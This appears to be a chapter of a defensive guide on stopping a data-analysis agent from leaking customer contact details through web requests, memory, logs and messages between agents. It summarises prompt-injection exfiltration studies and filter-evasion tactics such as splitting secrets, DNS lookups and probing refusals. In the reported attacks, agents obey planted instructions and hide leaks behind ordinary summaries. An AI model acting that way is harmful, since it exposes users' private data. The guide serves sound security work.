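Some scanners measure entropy instead, which is high when text uses many different characters about equally often. Randomly generated passwords and access keys tend to have high entropy. If *pᵢ* is the share of the text made up of the *i*-th distinct character, the entropy in bits per character is:

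```
H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ
```

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, used a filter that blocks any parameter value longer than 10 characters if its entropy is above 4.0. Applied to decoded search text from the example, that rule gives these results:

| Search text | Entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `Brandt Logistics` | 3.63 | Allow |
| `m.okafor@brandt.example` | 3.88 | Allow |
| `Brandt Logistics Maria Okafor m.okafor@brandt.example` | 4.35 | Block |
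| `Brandt Logistics lost freight contract spring 2026` | 4.08 | Block |

The filter blocks the full leak and a useful search that contains no personal data, but it allows the email address by itself. The entropy score depends partly on length, because longer text usually contains a wider variety of characters. Names and email addresses are made of ordinary words, so entropy is the wrong measure for them.

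Both methods are less reliable when the data changes form. The same fact can appear in another encoding, in another language or as a description, and a pattern written for one form won't match the others. If a value is split across several requests, each part may be too short or too generic to match. The program can decode standard encodings and examine a session's requests together, but nobody can list every way of expressing a fact.

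### Trained detectors

A trained detector is a model that marks names, addresses and other personal details in a text. It can recognise `Maria Okafor` as a name without matching it to a fixed pattern. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* recommends running a detector on everything an agent outputs, including messages to other agents and text it saves to memory, and masking or blocking what it finds. AWS also lets firms train detectors for their own types of data.

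For a web search, blocking works better than masking, because `Brandt Logistics` followed by two placeholders is unlikely to find anything.

Applying the same filter to every output would also hide email addresses that belong in the analyst's internal report. AWS warns that if masking is too broad, users find ways around it. The firm should therefore apply the strict filter to web requests and a looser one to files that only staff can open.

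Most of the blocked requests may be false alarms. Suppose 10 of the analyst's 2,000 searches contain contact details, and a detector blocks 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It would stop nine or ten leaks and about 40 harmless searches. Many of the 40 would probably be searches for companies named after people, such as Pell & Sons Joinery.

AWS recommends logging the type of data, the action and the destination each time the filter finds something, and setting an alarm for a rise in detections. A sudden increase could indicate a planted instruction, or just a change in how the model writes its searches.

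### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan and colleagues at eBay published their test of destination and content checks in February 2026. They asked an agent to summarise a web page while its context contained a made-up secret. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server they controlled. They varied where on the page the instruction appeared, whether the agent reached the page through a redirect, and whether the agent was told to send the secret whole or in parts. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

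The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 runs (88.1%). It never did so in the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer was an ordinary summary with no sign of the leak. A firm that reviewed only its agent's answers would have missed nearly all of these attacks, but a log of outgoing requests would have recorded them all.

Dividing the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to detect. The agent contacted the server in about 77% of the runs with a divided secret, compared with 99% of the runs in which it was meant to send the secret whole. The first request contained sensitive data in 26.3% of the divided runs, compared with 96.7% of the others. Lan and colleagues also report a rate of 15.8% for the first three requests in the divided runs. That can't be right, because by their definition any run that leaks in its first request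 also leaks within its first three.

The 88.1% is a poor estimate for current agents. All the runs used one model with 7 billion parameters, the developer's instructions were minimal, and the researchers deliberately chose conditions that favoured the attacker. The comparison of defences is more useful. Each row covers 30 runs with the instruction in the body of the page and the secret sent whole:

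| Defence | Runs with an attempt | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.000 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 66.7% | 0.667 |
| Delimiters marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 1.000 |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 0.567 |
| Host allowlist | 100% | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0 |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0 |
| All of these | 0% | 0 |

The allowlist result is convincing because it follows from how an allowlist works. The model attempted the leak in every run, and the program refused every request. But the hostile host wasn't on the list, so the test didn't cover a listed site that an attacker had compromised or one that redirects visitors elsewhere. Lan and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The test also didn't cover data sent by mistake to a listed host, which is what happens with `search.example`.

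The results for the keyword and entropy filters are harder to believe. A filter examines a request after the model has proposed it, so adding one shouldn't change how often the model tries to send data. Attempts stayed at 100% with the allowlist, but fell to 23.3% with the keyword filter and to zero with the entropy filter.

Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids high-entropy text when the filter is active, but they don't describe how the model could learn about the filter before its first attempt. For the keyword filter, they suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the secret. Rewritten secrets should have passed that filter and leaked, but Lan and colleagues recorded no leaks. Something else probably differed between the runs, perhaps the test software or what counted as an attempt.

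The paper's example secret also has an entropy of about 3.85, below the filter's threshold of 4.0. If the runs used a similar secret, the entropy filter wouldn't have blocked it. These zeros are therefore weak evidence that scanners work.

Lan and colleagues call their filter for suspicious addresses redirect detection, but none of the rules they list follows a redirect. The rules block numeric addresses, certain domain endings and a few words in the path. The address in their example attack contains one of the blocked words, but an ordinary directory such as `search.example` would match none of the rules.

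### Comparing the request with the records

The program already has the rows that `query_warehouse` returned, so it can search the decoded web address for the exact values in those rows. This finds `Maria Okafor` and `m.okafor@brandt.example` but ignores `info@brandt.example`, unless that email address is also in the table. The program should match full names only, because a search for the surname `Pell` would block every lookup of Tom Pell's company.

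The analyst may type the email address of a customer whose row the agent hasn't read in this session. To catch that address, the program can compare web requests with the whole contact list. The list can stay in the program's memory, outside the model's context.

Exact comparison still misses a value that the model has rewritten. Some systems compare meanings by turning each text into a list of numbers and measuring the distance between the lists. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* argues that this fails on short or restructured text, where distance doesn't reliably indicate how much the text reveals. Its system, FlowSeal, uses a separate language model to make the comparison.

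### FlowSeal

FlowSeal, published in September 2026, protects a personal assistant that holds someone's private records and deals with other people. The owner, or software acting for the owner, first registers the sensitive records and who may receive them. An interceptor, which is code outside the model, then handles each tool call as follows:

1. If the call reads data, the interceptor runs it and notes which registered records appear in the result.
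2. If the call writes or shares data, the interceptor extracts the content and the destination.
3. It runs the call if the owner trusts the destination, and blocks it if the owner has listed the destination as untrusted.
4. For any other destination, it lists the tainted records that the recipient has no permission to receive. If there are none, it runs the call.
5. Otherwise it gives those records and the proposed text to a separate model, the content checker, which answers with one word, `SAFE` or `BLOCKED`.
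6. It runs the call if the answer is `SAFE`. If not, it stops the call and tells the agent how to rewrite the text or request permission.

The checker doesn't receive the conversation, so another person's misleading account of the task doesn't reach it directly. It also runs whether or not the agent has recognised a privacy risk.

For the analyst's agent, the firm would first have to classify `fetch_url` as a tool that shares data. If the firm classified it as a tool that reads data, FlowSeal would run every request without checking the address. The firm would also have to scan the page that `fetch_url` returns.

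The firm should also register the contact details but not the company names. If the names were registered, the checker would have to block the search for Brandt Logistics, because it must block anything derived from a protected record. FlowSeal marks every registered record as tainted from the start, which is reasonable for one person's private facts. But with 2,000 customers, the checker would have to read all their contact details before each web request, unless the firm limited it to the rows from that session.

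The researchers tested FlowSeal against eight kinds of attack in which another party tried to persuade the agent to disclose something, often by presenting the disclosure as ordinary shared work. With FlowSeal, the agent leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. In one of these attacks, it leaked 0.5% with FlowSeal and 52.2% with a defence made only of instructions to the model.

Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. Agents with the best of five other defences completed 75.9%, but they leaked between 13.3% and 54.7% of the items under the paper's three new attacks. FlowSeal's protection is well worth a completion rate 3.5 percentage points lower.

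However, the harmless tasks never required the agent to share private data. In a separate test, where the owner would agree to share private data if asked, FlowSeal's agent delivered only 32.7% of the records, while agents with four other defences delivered between 61.0% and 85.6%. FlowSeal's agent delivered fewer mainly because it asked for permission less often. The low delivery rate matters little for company searches, which should never contain contact details, but it could be a nuisance when the analyst wants to send follow-up messages.

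FlowSeal comes with a proof that no text derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised destination, unless the checker wrongly answers `SAFE`. When the researchers replaced the checker with a rule that blocked everything to unknown recipients, the agent completed no harmless tasks. When they replaced it with a rule that allowed everything, leakage in one attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. FlowSeal is therefore useful only because the checker, which is a model, can usually distinguish text derived from protected records from other text. The researchers identify paraphrase as the model's main weakness.

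The tests didn't include planted instructions, so the 3.3% isn't an upper limit for an agent that reads hostile web pages. The checks also added about 37% to the running time.

### Which checks give a guarantee

| Check | Company search | Search with the contact's details | What the firm can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host allowlist that also covers redirects | Allow | Allow | No request goes to an unlisted host |
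| Addresses in an independent public index | Usually block | Block | The model didn't compose the address from private data |
| Stored pages only | Use a copy if there is one | Send nothing | Browsing sends no live request to the website |
| Exact comparison with the contact list | Allow | Block | No listed value leaves unaltered |
| Email pattern | Allow | Block | No text of that shape leaves |
| Entropy filter | Allow | Block | Nothing |
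| Trained detector | Probably allow | Probably block | Fewer leaks |
| FlowSeal's checker | Probably allow | Probably block | Fewer leaks, including some paraphrases |

The checks in the first three rows guarantee where requests go or which addresses the agent can open. These guarantees hold even if the model follows a planted instruction, provided that every route to the network passes through the check. Exact comparison and the email pattern reliably detect particular strings of characters, but they can miss an email address written in another form, so they only lower the rate of leaks. Trained detectors and model-based checkers lower it further, but they can both miss leaks and flag harmless requests.

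The analyst's firm already has an allowlist in its rules for `fetch_url`. It should add one line before any line that allows a request:

```
site or q, once decoded, contains an email address
or the full name of a customer contact                  block
```

With this line, the engine blocks the email address the analyst typed, so the last test in the firm's list passes. The agent can no longer search for a published address such as `info@brandt.example` either, but it can find the company by name.

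## Leaks that checks on tool arguments miss

The firm's rules check every call to `fetch_url`, but data can leave the agent in other ways. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out a principle they called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." A check protects only the paths that pass through it. *Metis* makes the same point about agents: *Metis* (2026) notes that two tools with the same effect can go through different checks, so a check should report which paths it covers. For the analyst's agent, that report might look like this:

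| Way out | Why the `fetch_url` rules miss it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Code or shell commands | The code opens its own connection | Network rules outside the agent's process |
| Links and images in the answer | The analyst's screen makes the request | Check every address before displaying it |
| Other agents | Another agent makes the request, without the label | Send labels with every message |
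| Saved memory | A later session reads the note as new text | Store the note's label or source columns |
| Logs | A monitoring service receives copies of tool calls | Keep personal data out of exported logs |
| The model provider | The program sends it the context before any check | A contract, hidden variables or the firm's own model |

### Code that opens its own connection

Many data agents have a tool that runs code, for example to draw charts. The policy engine receives the code as text and can't reliably predict what it will do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) therefore counts every process the agent starts as part of the agent, and treats mediation as complete only if isolation leaves the agent no way to act without it.

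*Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* (Willison, 2026) describes how planted text got Snowflake's own Cortex agent to run a harmful command without human approval. Snowflake had already fixed the flaw when the article was written. Willison prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process has permission to do, and to set the limits in a sandbox outside the agent.

Drawing a chart of cancellations needs no internet access, so the firm can run the code in a container with no network connection. If some code needs the web, the container's only route out should be a proxy that applies the `fetch_url` rules. The firm must also block the container's DNS lookups, which translate host names into numeric addresses, because a lookup sends the host name to other computers and that name can contain personal data. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces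 old vulnerabilities*, a security company's account of attacks on browsers with built-in agents, describes data leaving through DNS lookups even when the agent could open only approved sites.

Some newer systems check what a tool does while it runs. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a program that intercepts system calls, the requests a process makes to the operating system, before they take effect. It can block one connection and let the rest of the tool's work continue. If the program's preset profile doesn't cover a request, a language model decides whether the request is necessary and safe, and AgentBouncer reuses that decision for the rest of the run. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of remembered decisions, because permissions change. If an agent had permission to contact `search.example` before it read the customer table, that permission shouldn't still apply afterwards.

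*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can also delay an action until it has enough information to decide. This works well for file changes, since the agent can keep working on a private copy, but less well for web requests, because the agent usually needs the page before it can continue. For contact details, a fixed rule against outside connections is simpler than either system and doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

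### Links and images in the answer

The basic agent loop ends with the line `show reply to the user and stop`, and no policy check comes before it. If the reply contains an image address, the chat window may request the image as soon as it displays the reply. The image's host then receives the whole address, including any personal data in the query string. A link normally can't leak data this way until the user clicks it, but some applications fetch a preview first.

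Hidden variables can leak data even if the model never reads their values. The analyst is allowed to see Maria Okafor's email address, so the program fills in `#row1.email` when it displays the answer. If the model has put that variable inside a link to `search.example`, the program itself will insert the email address into the link's URL.

The firm should treat each web address in an answer as a proposed call to `fetch_url` and apply the same labels and rules. It could more simply load no outside images, turn off previews, and never fill in a variable inside a web address. Reports need the same treatment, because the program that opens a report may also load images.

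### Messages between agents

Suppose one of the firm's agents queries the warehouse, another searches the web, and a coordinator gives them instructions. As with the teams of CaMeL agents, contact details lose their label if the coordinator writes them into an instruction to the web agent. That agent's rules may then allow it to send them to an outside website.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often agents pass on data like this. Its 1,000 tasks covered healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 sensitive fields, of which the agents needed three. Each of five models did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. A run counted as a leak if an unneeded field appeared in a channel.

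AgentLeak can record seven channels: final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs and files. The main test covered three of them:

| Channel | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | None to measure | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | None to measure | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Adding a second agent reduced leaks in the final answers but increased the total exposure. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, data leaked through an internal channel but not in the final answer. An audit of final answers would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations such an audit would miss, but it is a share of all runs, including those that didn't leak.

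Messages leaked about as often without an attack (69.3% of runs) as with the strongest attacks (66.3%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates, at 3.3% for final answers and 28.1% for messages. Newer models have since replaced all five that were tested. The 68.8% also includes leaks between agents in which no data left the company. For example, if the coordinator gives the web agent a contact's email address, AgentLeak counts a leak even if the web agent never uses it. However, any web search that included the address would then send it to an outside website.

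In a smaller test without attacks, a filter on final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 48% to 1%, but the internal leak rate stayed at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues also tried a filter on messages and memory in 120 tasks. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in tasks where the agents had to share data.

A filter can avoid some of that loss by checking who will receive the message. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) describes RECONS, which looks for protected values in a message and replaces only those the receiving agent is not allowed to have. Across the paper's tests, RECONS reduced unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25%. Removing every detected value reduced it to 28.3%, but let through only 20.5% of permitted disclosures, compared with 94.1% for RECONS.

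Of the disclosures that remained with RECONS, 95.5% happened because it failed to detect a protected value. RECONS needs a detector because the messages are plain text. If the warehouse's labels travelled with the values, the program could use them to identify which values to protect. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of CaMeL works this way, sending variables separately from the instruction.

### An attack that passes through several agents

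*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which an orchestrator coordinated two other agents, one that queried a database and one that sent emails. The database had a public table of employees and a private table with their Social Security numbers. The query agent could read the private table only when a user with the right privileges made the request.

The attacker had no such privileges but could put text in the public table. When a privileged user asked an ordinary question, the query agent could read the planted text and fetch the private numbers. Its reply could then cause the orchestrator to have the numbers emailed out. In the analyst's warehouse, an outsider might be able to plant such text in `cancel_reason`.

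Naik and colleagues ran each of five models 3,000 times. Half the runs used attacks written without knowledge of the database's structure. With those attacks, the numbers reached the attacker about once in every:

- 7 to 9 questions for GPT-4.1-mini
- 14 to 20 questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash
- 34 to 56 questions for GPT-4.1

The ranges cover three database sizes, and size made no consistent difference. These attacks never worked against o4-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, although o4-mini leaked once when the attacker knew the database's structure. The planted text was present in every attack run, so the rates don't account for the difficulty of getting it into the database. Once it is there, a company where 100 employees each ask one question a day could expect a leak about every five days, even at one success in 500 questions.

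Claude Sonnet 4 lost its advantage when it was only the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents. In that setup, an attack succeeded every 6 to 16 questions. The query agent had paraphrased the planted instruction, so its reply to the orchestrator didn't look suspicious. Labels would have still applied after the paraphrase. The reply would be labeled untrusted because the query agent had read untrusted text, and private because it contained the numbers, so a permitted-flow rule would block the email however the reply was worded.

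### Logs and the model provider

In another AgentLeak test with 100 tasks per model, agents put unneeded sensitive data into tool inputs in 62% to 86% of tasks. Logs contained such data more often because they also recorded the model's reasoning. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 74% for tool inputs and 85% for logs.

The firm needs a record of requests to investigate a breach, so it can't stop logging. It can keep the full record on its own machines, open only to incident investigators. An outside monitoring service needs only the tool's name, the variables' names and the policy engine's decision. Error messages need the same care, because they often repeat the failed call's arguments.

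The model provider receives the context before the policy engine has a tool call to check. Trail of Bits treats an outside provider as a separate trust zone for this reason. A contract can govern what the provider does with the data, while hidden variables keep the contact details from reaching the provider. GAAP is the strictest approach, asking permission before it shows the provider's model any private value. The firm should also turn off any web search that the provider runs on its own servers, because the firm's policy engine can't check those requests before they go out.

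### Saved memory

Suppose the agent saves a note about this quarter's cancellations, and a colleague's agent reads it next quarter. If the program saved only the text, the new session has no record that the note came from staff-only data. The full version of Costa and colleagues' loop prevents this by saving a label with everything a tool writes.

*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) proposes also recording which columns the data came from. In its example, a finance agent uses customers' incomes to pick out high-value customers and stores the list. The list contains no incomes, so a filter on its content would find nothing to block. But a marketing agent that isn't allowed to read incomes could use the list to learn which customers earn a lot.

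Their program records the tables, columns and filters behind each stored result. If *S(a)* is the set of sensitive columns behind result *a*, and *P(d)* is the set of columns department *d* may read, the program releases *a* to *d* only if *S(a)* ⊆ *P(d)*. Otherwise it looks for an older result that the department is allowed to see, or computes a new one from permitted columns. The analyst's firm could treat every outside website as a department that may read no sensitive columns.

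Storing the columns also helps when the rules change. If the firm later decides that `cancel_reason` is more sensitive than it thought, it can find every note that used the column and update the labels.

Sangaraju and Vissa prove that the rule works if the record of columns is complete. In simulations of two databases, ordinary shared memory leaked data in 18.8% and 25.5% of cases. Their rule reduced this to zero, but cut the share of requests that memory could answer from 95.8% to about 82%. When the program recorded only half the columns, data leaked in 16.3% and 10.3% of cases. The leaks stopped once the record was 75% complete in one database and 90% complete in the other.

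A test with a real agent had no leaks in nine exchanges, which would be unsurprising even if the true leak rate were 25%. A leak is also possible when the agent's SQL reads from a view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table. Sangaraju and Vissa's program may record the view's name and miss the sensitive column behind it, so the result could get out. They say the program would only block too much, because it blocks a result when it can't work out the columns, but here it would get the columns wrong without detecting the error. To prevent this, the program needs the definitions of all views. It also handles only SQL results for now, so a note that the model writes in its own words still needs the context label.

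### A shared gateway

A company with many agents may prefer to enforce its rules in one place. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a gateway that receives every MCP tool call before the tool's server does. A developer or administrator marks the data each tool reads and the places it writes to as high or low confidentiality. The gateway keeps a label for the session and updates it after each call.

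For the analyst, `query_warehouse` would read high-confidentiality data and `fetch_url` would write to a low-confidentiality destination, so the gateway would block any web request after the query. Making the web request first might not help. In the thesis's one case study, SAMOS stops an agent that has read a public GitHub issue from opening private code, because the session already contains public material. Under the same rule, an agent that had looked up Brandt Logistics couldn't query the warehouse. Ntousakis suggests a separate low-confidentiality session for public research, but leaves it to future work.

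Tool descriptions in SAMOS can also list the network addresses, files and programs a tool needs, and an administrator can turn that list into limits on the tool's container. These limits cover some paths that the gateway can't, such as a connection opened by the tool's own code.

The gateway works only if agents use it. A user connects by listing the gateway in a settings file instead of the original servers, so someone who lists a server directly would bypass every rule. To prevent this, the firm should make its MCP servers accept connections only from the gateway. SAMOS also assumes that the tools behave correctly and that someone has labelled them correctly.

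### Agents inside a browser

If the agent works inside the analyst's own browser, it can open sites where the analyst is logged in. Trail of Bits found that such browsers reuse the user's cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, for the agent's requests. Text planted on one site could therefore get the agent to read private data from another. Browsers normally prevent a page from doing this with the same-origin policy, which restricts how one site's scripts can read another site's data.

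Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's web tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies or history. In the longer term, it proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's session. The program would list the origin of every page and file the agent has read, and apply these rules:

- With no origins on the list, the agent may contact any site.
- With one origin, it may contact only that origin.
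- With several, it may make no requests.

Web search counts as several origins, so the agent could use it only while the list was empty.

If the firm counted the warehouse as an origin, the agent couldn't contact `search.example` after the query. This would block the leak without labels on the data, but it would also block the search for Brandt Logistics. The rules are less protective on sites where users can message each other. In one of Trail of Bits' attacks, a message on Instagram got the agent to collect the user's contacts, and the agent could have sent them out through Instagram's chat, which would involve only one origin. Trail of Bits says the proposal needs more research and gives no test results for it.

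### What a company lookup reveals

Even if every path has a check, the choice of requests can disclose private data. The name `Brandt Logistics` is public, but if the agent looks up only companies that cancelled, and the operator of `search.example` guesses this, the operator learns from each lookup that the company cancelled. This is an implicit flow, which explicit secrecy permits. Saltzer and Schroeder called this problem traffic analysis, in which an intruder sees only patterns of use and infers the content.

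This usually reveals something about a business, not a person. But if the agent looks up only businesses that are closing, a search for Pell & Sons Joinery reveals that its owner, Tom Pell, is closing it.

An observer may not need the search text to infer what an agent was asked. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines what an internet provider could learn from which hosts an agent contacts and when. The agents visited 70 to 140 hosts per question. By the paper's measure, guesses from this record alone recovered over 73% of what the question was for and which field it concerned.

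The operator of a search service sees more, because it receives the words of each query. Gurung and colleagues tested whether such an observer could also guess the agent's research question. A question like "Why did these customers leave?" may reveal more about the firm than any single company name.

Banning all implicit flows would require non-interference, meaning the agent's requests couldn't depend on which companies had cancelled. But the analyst wants research on exactly those companies. Almost any useful search after a warehouse query depends on the query's result in this way, and so does a decision not to search.

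### Partial remedies

| Remedy | What the website can still learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the list of requests before reading the cancellations | Which companies are on the full list | Many unneeded lookups and no follow-up searches |
| Research companies in a separate session | Which companies cancelled | A second agent and a controlled handover |
| Limit the number of requests | A few private facts | Less complete research |
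| Add decoy lookups | Which companies probably cancelled | Extra requests |

The strongest protection is to fix the list of lookups before the agent reads any private data. Suppose the firm has 2,000 business customers and 40 of them cancelled. The program could look up all 2,000 in alphabetical order at a steady pace, store the pages, and only then let the agent read the cancellations. The website might work out that these are the firm's customers, but not which ones cancelled. If the customer list is also secret, the program could look up every company in a public trade register instead. Writing the agent's steps in advance, as CaMeL does, isn't enough, because a loop over the cancelled customers still sends 40 requests that reveal who they are.

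When an agent researches customers who cancelled, the web searches can run in a separate session from the warehouse queries. The warehouse session passes only company names to a web agent that has never read the other columns, so the web agent can't leak customers' email addresses or choose its searches based on why each customer left. The warehouse session should pass a list of public fields, because a free-text message could contain private data. The company names on the list still reveal which customers cancelled.

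Request limits mainly prevent large leaks. An agent that can choose among 2,000 company pages can convey a nine-digit customer number in three requests. A limit of 20 requests would stop the agent from revealing the whole customer table this way, but not from revealing one customer's details.

Limiting the sites an agent visits may harm its reports less than expected. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, restricting an agent to a tenth of its usual sites barely changed the quality score of its reports, which was 8.54 instead of 8.55. A model's rating of how well an observer could reconstruct the question fell from 0.415 to 0.225. Adding one decoy question reduced that rating to between 0.19 and 0.285, depending on how the real and decoy visits were mixed. Decoys make the observer less certain but don't guarantee that the question stays hidden.

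For ordinary business customers, a separate session with a request limit seems enough, since the firm already accepts lookups by name. A fixed list is worth its drawbacks when being a customer is sensitive, for example if the firm sells software to addiction clinics run by solo practitioners.

### What a refusal reveals

A blocked call can also leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to read a protected file. The refusal shows that the file exists, and the agent can report this in a later message that contains none of the file's text.

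The firm's own rules have this weakness. The policy engine blocks any search that contains the full name of someone on the contact list, even if the agent has never read the list. A blocked search for a person's name therefore reveals to the agent that the person is probably a contact. Planted instructions could make the agent test several names and leak the results through its next permitted requests.

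Chinaei's system, ARM, records each refusal and marks the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. ARM blocked all three attacks in a small test, but it can also flag a harmless call that follows a refusal. Chinaei considers full tracking of implicit flows impractical, because nobody can see how a refusal affected the model's reasoning.

The policy engine should therefore give the model the same short message whichever rule blocked the call, and keep the details for the firm's log. This makes it harder for the agent to correct an accidental violation, but the program can state the general rules at the start of the session. The message still shows that the call was blocked, so the program should also count refusals and end the session after, say, three.
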